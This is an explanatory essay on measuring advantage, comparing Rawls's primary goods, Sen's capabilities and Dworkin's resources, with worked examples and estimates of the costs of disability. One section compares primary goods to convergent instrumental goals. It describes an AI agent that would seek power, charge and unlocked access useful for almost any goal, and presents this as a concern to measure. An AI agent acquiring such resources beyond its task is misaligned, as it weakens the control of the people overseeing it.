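# Capabilities or resources: how to measure all-purpose advantage in people and AI agents

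## What is being measured, and what are the candidates?

A measure of advantage is a standard for judging who is better placed than whom. A government uses one when it draws a poverty line. Philosophers of justice need one to argue about what a society owes its members, and AI safety researchers have built several to estimate how much power an artificial agent has. Some measures count what a person or agent holds, such as money or legal rights. Others try to measure what the holder can do or reach with it. The philosophical argument over which to use goes back to John Rawls's theory of justice and Amartya Sen's criticism of it in the 1970s.

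Suppose that Ruth and Karl have the same income. Karl can walk, while Ruth uses a wheelchair, which she pays for out of her income, and can go only where there is a ramp or a lift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) uses a similar case. The two are equal in income, but Karl can get around more easily and has more money left for everything else. Ruth may well be more content, since she may be more cheerful by temperament. More facts about them will not settle who is better off until someone says in what respect to compare them.

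### Equality of what?

*Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), a lecture at Stanford University, gave the problem its usual name. Sen, an economist and philosopher then at Oxford, asked people who already cared about equality what they wanted to equalise. A review of his later book *Inequality Reexamined* in The New York Review of Books argues that logic requires an answer, because things can be equal only in some respect, just as a count must be a count of something. The stage in Bartók's opera *Bluebeard's Castle*, for example, holds two singers, five people or one opera, depending on what one counts.

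The same review reports Sen's claim that nearly every theory of how to order a society demands equality of something. Libertarians, who oppose redistribution, want equal rights, and free marketers want equal access to the market. On this reading, they disagree with socialists about which variable to equalise. The choice matters only because people differ. With Ruth and Karl, for example, equalising one variable leaves another unequal. If everyone had the same body, needs and surroundings, equal incomes would also bring equal health and mobility, and the choice of variable would hardly matter.

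The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* separates the "metric" of a theory of justice (what it compares) from its "rule" (how that should be distributed). If the metric is income, for example, the rule could be to equalise it, maximise the total, or raise the income of the poorest first. Each of these rules needs a metric, so the choice of metric matters even to people who don't value equality.

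Measuring advantage is difficult when people's aims differ or are unknown to whoever is comparing them. If everyone wanted the same thing, we could measure how much of it each person had. But one person wants to found a monastery and another wants to race motorcycles, and a public official should not decide which life is better. In *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), Rawls took such differences to be the normal condition of a free society, whose citizens hold conflicting ideas of a good life that no common scale can rank. He also noted that people rightly use different standards when comparing each other for different purposes. A friend choosing a birthday present considers what will please, and a doctor considers medical need. Rawls wanted a standard only for judging a society's main institutions.

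### Four candidates

The oldest answer is welfare, meaning how satisfied a person is, understood as either pleasure or the fulfilment of desires. It is attractive because it accepts whatever aims people have. But people adjust their desires to what they can expect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who are very sick but sincerely report that their health is fine.

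A resource is a means that someone holds or has access to, such as income, a legal right, a bicycle, or a supply of electricity. A resource measure covers only the means themselves, not what the holder can do with them.

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being nourished, moving about or taking part in an election. A person's capability, in Sen's sense, is the set of combinations of functionings she could achieve. Someone fasting and someone starving may have the same functioning, since both are undernourished, but the person fasting could eat.

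The word "combinations" in that definition matters because a list of separate opportunities would not show which of them a person can have together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent in a country with few social services, who could take a job that feeds the family or stay at home to look after the children, but could not do both.

Many writers restrict these definitions to functionings that people have reason to value. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues against this in a 2017 book on the approach. Being depressed is a functioning, and so is belonging to a criminal network. Theorists should judge openly and separately whether a functioning is good. Her neutral definition is more useful for any comparison with AI, where the worry is often about things that an agent could do but should not.

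A conversion factor is any feature of a person, society or environment that determines how far someone can turn a given resource into functionings. The standard example is a bicycle. How much it increases a person's mobility depends partly on facts about her, such as whether she has the use of her legs and has learned to ride. It also depends on whether local custom allows women to cycle and whether there are decent roads.

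The four candidates therefore lie along one causal path. A person starts with resources, and conversion factors determine which combinations of functionings those resources put within reach. She picks one combination, lives it, and feels more or less satisfied. One can measure advantage at any of these points. Rawls measured resources, while Sen wanted to measure the set of combinations the person could choose from.

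### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book that first appeared in 1971, proposed to compare people by their primary goods, or "things that every rational man is presumed to want". Some primary goods are natural, such as health, vigour and intelligence. Society influences these but does not hand them out directly, so Rawls left them out of the measure and kept to the social ones. The 1982 essay sorts these under five headings and gives a reason for each:

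- Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and association. People need them to work out what they think worth pursuing, and to change their minds.
- Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, which let people act on their aims, including newly revised ones.
- The powers of offices and positions of responsibility, which give scope to people's capacities for self-government.
- Income and wealth, which people can exchange for the means to a very wide range of ends.
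- The social bases of self-respect, meaning those features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a sense of their own worth and pursue their aims with confidence.

To argue that a rational person would want these things, whatever her plan of life, Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their class, their talents, their generation or even their own aims, so they need some way to choose to their own advantage without knowing what they want. Rawls answered, in a later section of *A Theory of Justice*, that they can assume they would rather have more of the primary goods than less. They know that in general they should protect their liberties, widen their opportunities and enlarge their means, and that is enough to rank the alternatives. The assumption can turn out false. Once the veil lifts, some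 of them may discover that they hold a religious view on which wealth is a burden. Rawls replied that nobody forces them to accept the larger share, so they lose nothing by having planned for it.

Much of the argument depends on that reply, which assumes only that extra means help most plans and that people can decline them when they don't. By 1982, though, Rawls no longer wanted the list of primary goods to rest on facts about what people usually want. He wrote that a survey of people's final ends might find few in common, and he based the list instead on a conception of citizens as people able to act justly and to form and revise an idea of the good. Primary goods are what such citizens need. His work therefore gives the idea of an all-purpose means two possible foundations, one in what happens to be useful for many ends and the other in an ideal of the person.

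Rawls argued for measuring means rather than satisfaction, while acknowledging the objection that people want means only for what they bring. His reason was that citizens could agree on a public, objective measure of means but not on how to estimate happiness, let alone on whose plan of life has more value. For example, anyone can look up whether the law protects freedom of conscience. Income is harder to measure well but, unlike contentment, is a matter of public record.

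He also thought that a satisfaction measure gives some people claims they should not have. The 1982 essay imagines one person content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. On equal incomes they are unequally satisfied, so equalising satisfaction would mean giving the wine lover more. Rawls held that this is unfair to the person with plain tastes, who has presumably fitted her wants to the income she could expect. He said plainly that this argument assumes people can revise their tastes. A strict welfare measure also counts enjoyment of other people's lesser freedom according to its intensity, though nobody should have to weigh such pleasures at all. Sen accepted the force of this example and observed that it works even if one holds only that such pleasures count for less than others of the same strength.

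Rawls's measure is also easier to apply than it looks. His "difference principle" allows inequalities in income and authority only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Someone applying it has to identify the worst-off group and check whether its position improves, but doesn't have to calculate how far above it everyone else is. The basic liberties are to be equal for all, so they don't need to be compared, and the simplest version compares only income and wealth. Fuller versions also require deciding how much authority is worth how much income. Rawls proposed asking what mixture a representative member of the worst-off group would rationally prefer, and admitted that the answer relies on intuitive estimates.

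All this depends on Rawls's assumption that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range. He put disability and special medical needs aside for later. The reply about expensive tastes does not apply to Ruth, because she did not cultivate her need for a wheelchair. Sen's objection starts from cases like hers, since people differ in what they can do with the same goods.

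Authors in this debate mean different things by "resources". In *Resources versus capabilities* (2006), the economist Hilde Bojer argues that the "resourcism" of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin is radically different from that of Rawls. Rawls's measure covers income and wealth, along with liberties and offices. Dworkin also counted a person's own physical and mental powers as resources, so on his account Ruth and Karl do not hold equal resources. An argument that defeats Rawls's version of resourcism may therefore not defeat Dworkin's. Bojer would drop the term and speak of "economic goods" instead. The term still works for the general view that justice should compare people by their resources, provided one asks each time what counts as a resource.

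### Agents, goals and means that serve almost any goal

The parallel question in AI research starts from an agent, which is any system that chooses actions based on what it observes in order to bring about some result, called its goal. Researchers can write a goal as a set of target states ("the parcel is in room 12") or as a utility function, which scores outcomes by how strongly the agent prefers them. In much of the mathematical work, they write it as a reward function R, which assigns a number R(s) to each state s of the world.

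 An agent with this kind of goal seeks a large total of reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the present state, s₁ is the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state worth 10 that is two steps away adds 8.1 to the total.

A convergent instrumental goal is something useful for achieving a wide range of final goals, and the usual examples are survival and money. Suppose a robot in an office building has a goal that might be to deliver parcels, water the plants or map the corridors, and an observer may not know which. A charged battery and unlocked doors would help with all three. The claim is that such things would be useful for almost any goal, but there are exceptions. A robot whose only aim is to be switched off has no use for the battery, much as Rawls's ascetic has no use for wealth. Whether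 a particular trained system actually seeks such things is a separate, empirical question.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has directly compared this idea to primary goods, which it closely resembles. Both are ways to judge the position of a person or agent without knowing their aims, by looking for things that help whatever those aims are. The purposes differ, since a theory of justice is meant to guide what people receive, while a measure of an AI agent's power is usually meant to warn that the agent has too much.

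The same choice of measure arises with software agents. Two agents might have the same budget of computing time, but only one can write programs that use it. They are equal in resources but far apart in what they can attain. Anyone who measures what they can attain must first specify which goals to consider and what counts as attaining them.

In AI, "capability" usually means a model's proficiency at tasks such as coding or translation, which is what the programming agent has more of. "Skill" is a better word for that, because capability in Sen's sense depends on a person's resources and surroundings as well as on the person herself. A model that can find security flaws in software keeps that skill on a computer with no network connection, but it can do very little with it there.

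## Why can equal resources leave people unequally free, and by how much?

Ruth and Karl are equal on Rawls's index of primary goods because they have the same income and rights. In *Equality of What?*, Sen argued that this result is a mistake, and that measuring satisfaction instead would not reliably correct it. He tested each theory on the same case, in which a fixed amount of income is divided between a person with a disability and a person without one.

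### One case, three theories

Suppose two people are to share 100 units of income. The first has a disability. The second is what Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard", who gets twice as much satisfaction as the first from any given income. Utilitarians want the largest total satisfaction, so they would divide the income until one more unit would add the same amount to either person's satisfaction. The wizard would gain more from an extra unit if their incomes were equal, so he ends up with the larger income. The person with a disability is then worse off in two ways, because he gets less satisfaction from any given income and also has less income.

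To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the wizard gets satisfaction of 2√x from an income of x, and the other person gets √x. An extra unit of income adds the same satisfaction for both when the wizard has four times the other person's income, so the utilitarian division of 100 units is 80 to 20. This yields a total satisfaction of about 22.4, compared with 21.2 for an equal split.

Someone who wants people to be equally satisfied would reverse those shares, since the person with a disability needs 80 units to be as satisfied as the wizard is with 20. Under Rawls's difference principle, each of them gets 50, because the principle compares only their primary goods and the disability makes no difference to those.

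Equal satisfaction therefore looks like the theory that helps. Sen then changed one detail. Suppose that the person with a disability is just as satisfied as anyone else, because he is cheerful by nature, or has modest hopes, or expects a reward in the afterlife. He still gains less than the wizard from each extra unit of income. In the figures above, we can add a fixed amount of cheerfulness to his satisfaction, so that the two are equally satisfied on 50 units each. His share of the 100 units is then as follows:

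| Aim | Disability lowers his satisfaction | He is contented all the same |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total satisfaction | 20 | 20 |
| Equal satisfaction | 80 | 50 |
| Equal primary goods | 50 | 50 |

Once he is contented, none of the theories gives him more than half. He still cannot get about without help, and the help still costs money. Many people would say that he has a claim to some of it, even though the money would not produce a great deal of satisfaction and he is neither unhappy nor short of primary goods. His claim rests on the fact that he cannot move about. None of the three theories takes account of this, so combining them does not help. Sen proposed to count such facts directly, under the name "basic capabilities". His other examples were being able to meet one's nutritional needs, to be clothed and sheltered, and to take part in the life of the community.

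A utilitarian can reply that a wheelchair helps its owner so much that buying him one would often add more satisfaction than giving the money to the wizard. Sen agreed that this can happen. But nothing guarantees it, and a person's claim to help should not depend on how efficiently he turns money into satisfaction. A utilitarian could also scale satisfaction so that each unit has the same moral importance by definition. Utilitarianism would then never give the wrong answer, but only because we had already decided the answer when we chose the scale.

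Equalising satisfaction has a further problem, unrelated to disability. The usual version ranks situations by how satisfied the worst-off person is. Under this rule, we should raise that person from 1 to 2 even if someone else falls from 10 to 3. The case for doing so would be just as strong if the other person fell only from 4 to 3, or if a billion people fell from 10 to 3.

In his account of primary goods, Rawls set disability aside, arguing that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answered that leaving such cases out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also thought the problem extended far beyond hard cases. People's needs vary with their health, climate, working conditions and even body size, since larger people need more food and cloth.

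Sen called Rawls's focus on goods "fetishism" because he thought it treated goods as advantage in themselves, rather than treating advantage as a relation between a person and goods. A wheelchair is worth having because of where its user can go in it. Measures of satisfaction avoid this problem because they consider something goods do for people, but they cover only a person's mental reaction. Sen presented his own proposal as an extension of Rawls's, because Rawls too had justified primary goods by what people can do with them. For example, Rawls's list includes the social bases of self-respect, which people ultimately want for the sake of self-respect itself.

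Much depends on the judgement that the contented man still has a claim, which someone who thinks only satisfaction matters can deny. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, gave a harder example for that view: a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or political propaganda has made satisfied with his lot. It is difficult to believe that he is doing well. This counts strongly against using satisfaction alone, though it doesn't show that capability should replace it. Sen himself said that his criticism of the other measures would stand even if his own proposal failed.

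A defender of resources can also answer that the contented man has fewer resources than the wizard if resources include bodily powers, as they do on Dworkin's wider definition.

### Why the same goods do more for some people

Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, sorted conversion factors into four groups:

- Personal differences, such as age, disability and proneness to illness. Someone who is ill may need more income than a healthy person to do the same elementary things. Some severe disabilities cannot be fully corrected however much anyone spends.
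- The physical environment, including climate, flooding and pollution. Braithwaite and Mont (2008), in *Disability and Poverty*, a World Bank paper, give an example from the Bank's own statistics. Its poverty line of one dollar a day suits poor countries in the tropics. In Europe and Central Asia people also have to heat their homes, buy warm clothes and eat more to keep warm, so the Bank used lines of $2.15 and $4.30 there.
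- Social conditions, such as public health care, schools and crime. A woman who can afford the bus may still have to stay at home after dark if the streets are dangerous.
- Differences in what a community expects of its members, which Sen called "relational". The more expensively other people dress, the more a person has to spend to look respectable.

Sen took his example of the last group from Adam Smith. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of Europe in his day a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Appearing in public without shame is the same functioning in both societies, but it cost more in eighteenth-century Europe. Someone whose income is high by world standards may therefore be unable to afford an elementary functioning at home. In Sen's terms, relative poverty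 in income can cause absolute poverty in capability.

One person can do little about the climate or local custom, but a community can change some of these conditions, for example by draining a flood plain or fitting ramps to public buildings. Braithwaite and Mont point out that this fits the "social model" of disability, which holds that people are disabled by the interaction between their bodies and their surroundings. On that view, a wheelchair user in a town where every entrance is level has the same impairment as Ruth but is much less disabled.

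The same cause can reduce both a person's income and what she can do with it. Sen calls the first effect the "earning handicap" and the second the "conversion handicap". An illness that stops someone working also means she needs more money for treatment and help. Income statistics show only the first effect, so they understate her poverty. They can also hide poverty within a household, because they usually assume everyone in it shares the money. If parents feed their sons better than their daughters, the difference will not show in the family's income, but it may show in the daughters' health and death rates.

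### The formal model

Sen put these ideas into mathematical form in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). His model relates the goods a person can get to the lives she can lead.

She starts with a bundle of goods, x, which lists the quantity of each good. Her income and legal claims normally let her choose among many bundles, and X is the set of those bundles.

Goods have characteristics, written c(x). A loaf of bread contains a certain amount of energy and protein, and people can share it with guests. These are facts about the loaf, so they are the same whoever owns it.

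Each way a person might use those characteristics is a function f, which turns characteristics into functionings. Someone might eat the bread herself or serve it to friends. Only some of these functions are open to a given person, and they make up the set F. A person with an intestinal parasite, for example, may absorb so little of her food that she stays undernourished on a diet that would be ample for someone else. Customs and public facilities also affect F.

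If she chooses the bundle x and the use f, the functionings she achieves are

b = f(c(x)).

Her capability is the set Q of everything she could achieve by choosing differently:

Q = { f(c(x)) : f in F, x in X }.

If Ruth and Karl have the same income and face the same prices, they have the same X. The function c is also the same for both, so any difference between their capability sets must come from F, which contains the conversion factors. Braithwaite and Mont describe turning goods into functionings as a production process, and disability as something that changes what a person can produce from the same goods.

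The model treats satisfaction as a further function of the functionings a person achieves. It represents the contented man as having a small set Q but reacting happily to what he gets from it.

A simple example has two functionings, nourishment and mobility, and measures each in units. Ruth and Karl have 100 units of money each. Nourishment costs both of them 1 per unit. Mobility costs Karl 1 per unit and Ruth 4. If N is the amount of nourishment and M the amount of mobility, their capability sets are:

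- Karl: every combination with N + M ≤ 100
- Ruth: every combination with N + 4M ≤ 100

Suppose each of them spends 60 on nourishment and the remaining 40 on mobility. Karl gets 40 units of mobility, but Ruth gets only 10. To match him, she would need to spend 160 on mobility, or 220 in all including nourishment.

The estimate that Ruth's disability costs 120 units depends on which of Karl's combinations she is trying to match. If Karl chose 90 units of nourishment and 10 of mobility, Ruth could match him with an income of 130. If he spent everything on mobility, she would need 400, which is also the smallest income that would put all of Karl's options within her reach.

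Even then the two would not have the same options, because with 400 units Ruth could buy four times as much nourishment as Karl. More money moves the boundary of her set outwards but doesn't change its slope, which differs from Karl's. Ramps and lifts that cut her cost of mobility to 1 would make the two sets identical without changing her income. Without them, if Ruth's income is between Karl's and 400 units, each can reach combinations that the other cannot, so deciding who is better off requires judging how much each functioning matters.

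### Why measure options and not achievements?

In this model, we could measure the combination b that a person achieves or the set Q from which she chose it. Achievement is much easier to observe. A doctor can weigh someone and test her blood, but these tests don't show what else she could have eaten.

Sen chose the set because of cases like fasting and starving, in which two people have the same b but only the person who is fasting has a Q that includes being well fed. A famine relief agency that measured only b could not tell which of them to send food to.

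Rawls could also accept another reason for measuring what people can achieve rather than what they do achieve, since it respects the differences between their aims. A government that tried to equalise achieved nourishment would have to persuade the person who is fasting to eat. If it tried instead to ensure that everyone could be well nourished, it could leave the decision to her. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen expressed this with a medieval distinction between "patients", whose needs deserve attention, and "agents", who decide for themselves what to value and how to pursue it.

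Achievements can also mislead because some of them may rise as a person's freedom falls. *Disability and multidimensional quality of life* (Anand, Roope and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical account in which some functionings increase when a person's capabilities shrink. In the example of Ruth and Karl, suppose that Karl divides his money equally and gets 50 units of each functioning. Ruth finds mobility so expensive that she mostly stays at home, spending 80 on food and 20 on mobility, which gives her 80 units of nourishment and 5 of mobility. Anyone who measured only nourishment would conclude that Ruth was better off, though Karl could have had everything that she has.

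Researchers can't use surveys to observe options that nobody took up, so they usually have to infer them from what people do, what they say they can afford, or their incomes. The inference is safest for things that hardly anyone would choose to go without. If many children in a district die of measles, we can assume their parents didn't want that outcome. The inference is much weaker for something like paid work, which some people are glad to avoid.

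### How large are the differences?

Official statistics already correct for one conversion factor, household size. A family of four does not need four times as much money as a person living alone, because its members share a kitchen and heating. Statisticians therefore divide household income by an "equivalence scale", a number that represents the household's needs. Ireland's national scale counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.66 and each child under 14 as 0.33, so a couple with €830 a week are as well off as a single person with €500. The scale makes no allowance for disability, and several researchers have tried to estimate how large that allowance should be.

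The best-known estimate comes from Wiebke Kuklys, who studied poverty in Britain. *A Monetary Approach to Capability Measurement of the Disabled* (Kuklys 2004) sets out the assumptions under which capability can be treated as household income adjusted for needs, and estimates the adjustment with equivalence scales. Braithwaite and Mont report that she used a sample from 1999 and a poverty line of 60 per cent of median income.

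Sen reports Kuklys's results in *The Idea of Justice*. In the population as a whole, 17.9 per cent of people lived in families below the poverty line, compared with 23.1 per cent of people in families with a disabled member. When Kuklys allowed for the extra income these families need because of the disability, their poverty rate rose to 47.4 per cent. The families' lower incomes account for the initial difference of about 5 percentage points. The further rise of about 24 points is an estimate of the conversion handicap.

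Sen mistakenly describes the total gap as nearly 20 points and attributes three-quarters of it to conversion. The gap between 47.4 and 17.9 per cent is 29.5 points, and conversion accounts for about 82 per cent of it. Even this corrected split is approximate, because the 17.9 per cent comes from unadjusted incomes and would also rise if one made the same allowance for every family that needs it.

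Kuklys expresses capability as a sum of money, so her estimate shows how much more income a family would need, but not what its members can do. It also assumes that money can make up for a disability, which Sen denies for some severe disabilities. In separate work, which Braithwaite and Mont summarise, she measured functionings more directly by combining survey answers into scores for health and housing. Income had no statistically significant relation to the health scores, and it had one to the housing scores in 2000 but not in 1991. This is some evidence that income is a poor guide to these functionings, though the surveys could have missed a weak relation.

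A more common approach, the "standard of living" method, compares households with the same income. If those with a disabled member can afford fewer of the ordinary things in life, the method attributes the difference to the costs of disability. Braithwaite and Mont give a version by the economists Asghar Zaidi and Tania Burchardt:

S = αY + βD + γX + k

Here S is a score for the household's standard of living, Y is its income, and D records disability. X now stands for other features of the household, such as its size, and k is a constant. The number α is the amount by which the score rises with each unit of income, and β, which is normally negative, is the change that goes with disability. The extra income that would bring a household with a disabled member back up to the same score is therefore

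E = −β/α.

For example, if the score rises by 1 point for each extra €100 a week and is 5 points lower where someone has a disability, the extra cost of disability is €500 a week. Zaidi and Burchardt found that the logarithm of income fitted British data better than income itself. Using the logarithm makes the extra cost a percentage of income, so it is larger in pounds for richer households.

Doorley, Kakoulidou and Simon (2025), in *Adjusting Estimates of Poverty for the Cost of Disability*, applied the method to a 2022 Irish survey of 4,660 households. They counted a household as disabled if at least one adult had a long-term health problem or disability that limited daily activities, and 30 per cent of households met this definition. One of their two scores used 15 items, including whether the household could keep its home warm, replace worn-out furniture and pay for a week's holiday.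 The other used people's own statements about whether they were in financial difficulty.

The estimated extra cost of disability is 52 per cent of the household's disposable income with one score and 59 per cent with the other. Doorley and colleagues calculate that this is between €488 and €555 a week on an average weekly income of €944. Where a member of the household had severe limitations, the estimate was 93 per cent. Doorley and Simon (2025) gave the Irish parliament poverty rates adjusted for this cost in *Opening Statement to Joint Committee on Social Protection, Rural and Community Development*. Subtracting the average cost from the incomes of disabled households raised the poverty rate among disabled people from 25 per cent to between 65 and 75 per cent, and the rate for the whole population by 10 to 14 percentage points.

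The researchers also tried a second method, which produced a much lower estimate. They used a survey from 2015 and 2016, in which 6,839 households recorded everything they spent for two weeks, to work out a new equivalence scale. In this scale, an additional adult with a disability counts for 9 per cent more than one without. On the national scale, that would raise the figure of 0.66 to about 0.72, so a couple in which one partner is disabled would need only about 4 per cent more income than a couple in which neither is. The new scale raised measured poverty among disabled people by about 4 percentage points, compared with at least 40 under the standard of living method.

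Part of the difference arises because spending data do not show unmet needs. A person who needs taxis but cannot afford them spends as little on them as someone who does not need them. The older survey also seems to have missed many disabled people, since only 6 per cent of its adults counted as disabled, compared with 18 per cent in the 2022 survey. Doorley and Simon therefore put more weight on the larger estimates and suggest that the smaller ones could serve as a lower bound.

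The larger estimates also have problems. The method attributes the whole difference in living standards to extra costs, but there are other possible causes. For example, a household left without savings after years of low earnings can afford less than one with savings, even if their current incomes and costs are the same. The estimates also rely on people's own answers, and Doorley and Simon warn of bias if respondents systematically overstate or understate their disability or what they can afford. Someone who has grown used to having little, like Sen's contented man, may report no difficulty, which would make the estimate too low.

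Researchers also disagree about whether the method covers needs that people cannot afford to meet. Doorley and colleagues think it does and regard this as its greatest strength, because the survey asks what households cannot afford. The systematised review *Estimating the magnitude and scope of disability-related direct costs* says that the method misses unmet needs and so probably underestimates the cost. Both views seem partly right. The method counts the cost of a wheelchair if buying it leaves a family unable to afford heating, because the family's score then falls. But if the family goes without the wheelchair and heats the house, the score doesn't change and the method finds no extra cost.

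Estimates by the same method also vary widely between countries. *The extra costs of disability in Chile* puts the cost at 46 per cent of household income. Scope, a charity that campaigns for disabled people, puts it at £1,095 a month in Britain in its *Disability Price Tag 2025*. Doorley and colleagues cite a European comparison from 2016 with estimates of 40 to 55 per cent for Ireland and up to 155 per cent for Sweden. Sweden has extensive public services, so it would be surprising if disability cost people so much more there. One possible explanation is that in a country where few people go without basic items, extra income hardly changes the score, so α is small. Dividing by a small α in the formula makes E large even if disability has only a modest effect on living standards.

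These studies are good evidence that income overstates how well off disabled people are, but they do not establish by how much. Estimates for one country range from 4 points to 40 or more, which is too wide a range to settle the size of a benefit. The studies also tell us little about poorer countries. Braithwaite and Mont reviewed 154 of the World Bank's poverty assessments and found only 11 that gave a poverty rate for households with disabled members. All 11 were from Europe and Central Asia, and none allowed for the extra costs of disability.

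Comparing whole countries avoids having to put a price on needs, because income can be compared directly with something people achieve. In *Commodities and Capabilities*, Sen compared national income with life expectancy in several developing countries. In the early 1980s, Brazil's income per head was about seven times Sri Lanka's, but Sri Lankans could expect to live about five years longer. Length of life is strictly an achievement, but so few people choose to die early that it's a fair guide to what they were able to do.

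The comparison shows that average income can be a poor guide to people's chances of survival, but not that Sri Lankans were better at converting the same resources into survival. Brazil's income was very unequally divided, so many Brazilians had far less than the average. Sri Lanka also provided free health care and subsidised food. If public services count as resources, poor Sri Lankans arguably had more resources than their incomes alone.

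## Can a wider definition of resources answer the objection?

Sen's criticism leaves open whether Rawls was wrong to measure resources at all or only measured too few of them. Rawls replied that his list already took account of what people can do, and that legislators could adapt it to illness and injury. Dworkin lengthened the list to count a person's physical and mental powers as resources, along with her money.

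### Rawls's reply to Sen

Rawls replied briefly in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and more fully in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). He agreed with Sen that basic capabilities matter, and said his account had always depended on them, because primary goods are what citizens need to act justly and to form and revise an idea of the good. Citizens need free speech, for example, to judge whether their government's policies are just.

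This is a good answer to the charge of fetishism, because it justifies each item on the list by what people can do with it. It doesn't answer the point about conversion, since the same money still does less for Ruth than for Karl. Rawls accepted that his index is fair only if citizens' needs are similar enough, and tried to show that it allows for more variation than Sen supposed.

Some of this variation is among people who can all take a full part in society. For instance, some people are more impartial or imaginative than others and would make better judges. Rawls saw no need to measure such differences. He thought that everyone should have the same rights and a fair chance of education, and that the people best suited to be judges would then have a better chance of becoming judges. He also thought it impossible in practice to measure the full range of people's capabilities scientifically.

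Illness and accidents are different because they can temporarily prevent someone from taking a full part in society. Rawls proposed leaving these cases to legislators, who, unlike the people behind the veil of ignorance, know how common each illness is and what treatment costs. Legislators can count public services, including health care and clean air, as part of people's income and wealth. They can also compare what people can expect to receive over a lifetime, which may be equal even if the amounts they actually receive differ. Suppose a health service costs €500 a year per person, and one person in ten falls ill each year and receives treatment worth €5,000. Everyone can expect to receive an average of €500 a year, although most people receive nothing in any given year.

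On Rawls's account, legislators should extend this care until any more of it would reduce what the worst-off group can expect overall. They should prioritize treatment that returns people to ordinary life, and cosmetic medicine would usually be a low priority. The care is meant to protect people's opportunities and their ability to use their rights, not only to supplement low incomes.

The reply leaves out people whose disabilities are so severe that they can never take a full part in society. Rawls thought it obvious that we have duties to them, but said he did not know whether his theory could cover those duties. Rawls added that if Sen could work out a plausible view of these cases, it might become part of the theory or a necessary complement to it. Sen was also open to combining the two views. According to *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, he argues that his view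 of capabilities fits best within Rawls's primary goods.

It is unclear where Ruth belongs in this scheme. Her disability is permanent, so she does not count as temporarily ill. If she works, votes and brings up children, she already takes a full part in society, and Rawls saw no need to measure differences among people who do. We could treat her wheelchair as health care, since it protects her opportunities. That seems a reasonable extension of Rawls's view, but the officials who decide what to provide would have to find out where she can and cannot go, which is the information about capability that Sen wanted.

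In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Andrew Williams and Otsuka debate Dworkin's alternative. Williams begins with two doubts about Rawls's reply. He says Rawls gives little guidance on how to weigh medical needs against other public spending, and that the idea of a normal, fully cooperating member of society is vague. An illness that prevents someone from working clearly gives her a claim to help, but it is harder to say whether an illness that makes her infertile does.

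Rawls considered a longer list and would have allowed leisure on it, since anyone can measure leisure in hours. A person who chooses to surf all day off Malibu would then not count among the worst off, because his extra leisure would make up for his lack of pay. Rawls said the list could even include developed abilities and physical pain, but he preferred to leave these out because reliable information about them is hard to get.

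### Dworkin's auction and insurance market

Dworkin's theory, published in 1981 and reprinted in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), counts abilities as resources. In *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, Clayton (2002) summarises it as requiring equal shares of "impersonal" resources, such as land and money, and compensation for deficits in "personal" resources, such as health and talent.

Dworkin explained equal shares by imagining castaways on an uninhabited island. Each receives the same number of clamshells to use as money, and an auctioneer sells everything on the island, adjusting the prices and dividing the lots until every lot is sold and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result passes what Dworkin called the "envy test", because nobody prefers another person's bundle of goods to their own. Anyone who did could have bid for it with the same number of clamshells. The test has nothing to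 do with the emotion of envy, according to course notes from Pomona College.

The auction allows for differences in taste, and it charges people for what they take from others. Someone who wants a scarce stretch of beach has to outbid everyone else who wants it, and then has less left to spend on other things.

The auction can't do the same for bodies. If Ruth and Karl both joined it, Ruth might well prefer Karl's bundle of goods together with his legs, but nobody can sell her his legs. Dworkin also rejected auctioning people's labour, because others would bid so much for the labour of a very productive farmer that she would have to spend most of her clamshells to buy her freedom. He called this the "slavery of the talented". The castaways also couldn't compensate each disabled person until the envy was gone, since for some disabilities no amount of money would be enough.

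His solution was to ask what insurance people would have bought:

1. Imagine that everyone has the same wealth and knows how common a disability is and what it costs to live with. They know their own values and how they feel about risk, but nobody knows who has the disability, so each assumes an average chance of having it.
2. Work out how much cover the average person would buy at a fair price.
3. Collect the premium from everyone as a tax.
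4. Pay the benefit to the people who actually have the disability.

Suppose that 20 people in a community of 1,000 have Ruth's disability. Everyone has 100 units of money, and a unit of mobility costs people with the disability 4 and everyone else 1. If we ignore the insurer's own costs, each person pays a premium of 2 per cent of the payout.

| What the payout covers | Payout | Premium per person |
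|---|---:|---:|
| Extra cost of 10 units of mobility | 30 | 0.6 |
| Extra cost of 40 units of mobility | 120 | 2.4 |
| Extra cost of 100 units of mobility | 300 | 6.0 |

How much cover people would buy depends on what they want. Suppose that everyone's satisfaction is

S = log N + log(M − 10),

where N is nourishment and M is mobility. On this formula, nobody could bear to live with 10 units of mobility or fewer, and beyond that point both goods matter equally. People who want the highest satisfaction they can expect on average would choose the payout of 30. After paying the premium, Karl has 99.4 units of money and Ruth has 129.4. Ten units of mobility cost Karl 10 and Ruth 40, so each has 89.4 left. If each spends half of that on nourishment and half on further mobility, they have the same nourishment, but Karl has about 55 units of mobility and Ruth about 21.

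If we removed the essential 10 units from the formula, people would buy no insurance. Mobility would still cost Ruth four times as much, but an extra unit of money would add the same satisfaction whether or not someone had the disability, so nobody would gain by moving money from one condition to the other. The economist John Roemer raised this kind of problem in the 1980s. Insurance puts money where people expect it to benefit them most, and Sen had criticised utilitarianism for treating disabled people in this way. Dworkin could reply that cautious people would buy more cover than the formula implies. That would raise the payout, but it might still not be enough for Ruth to get about.

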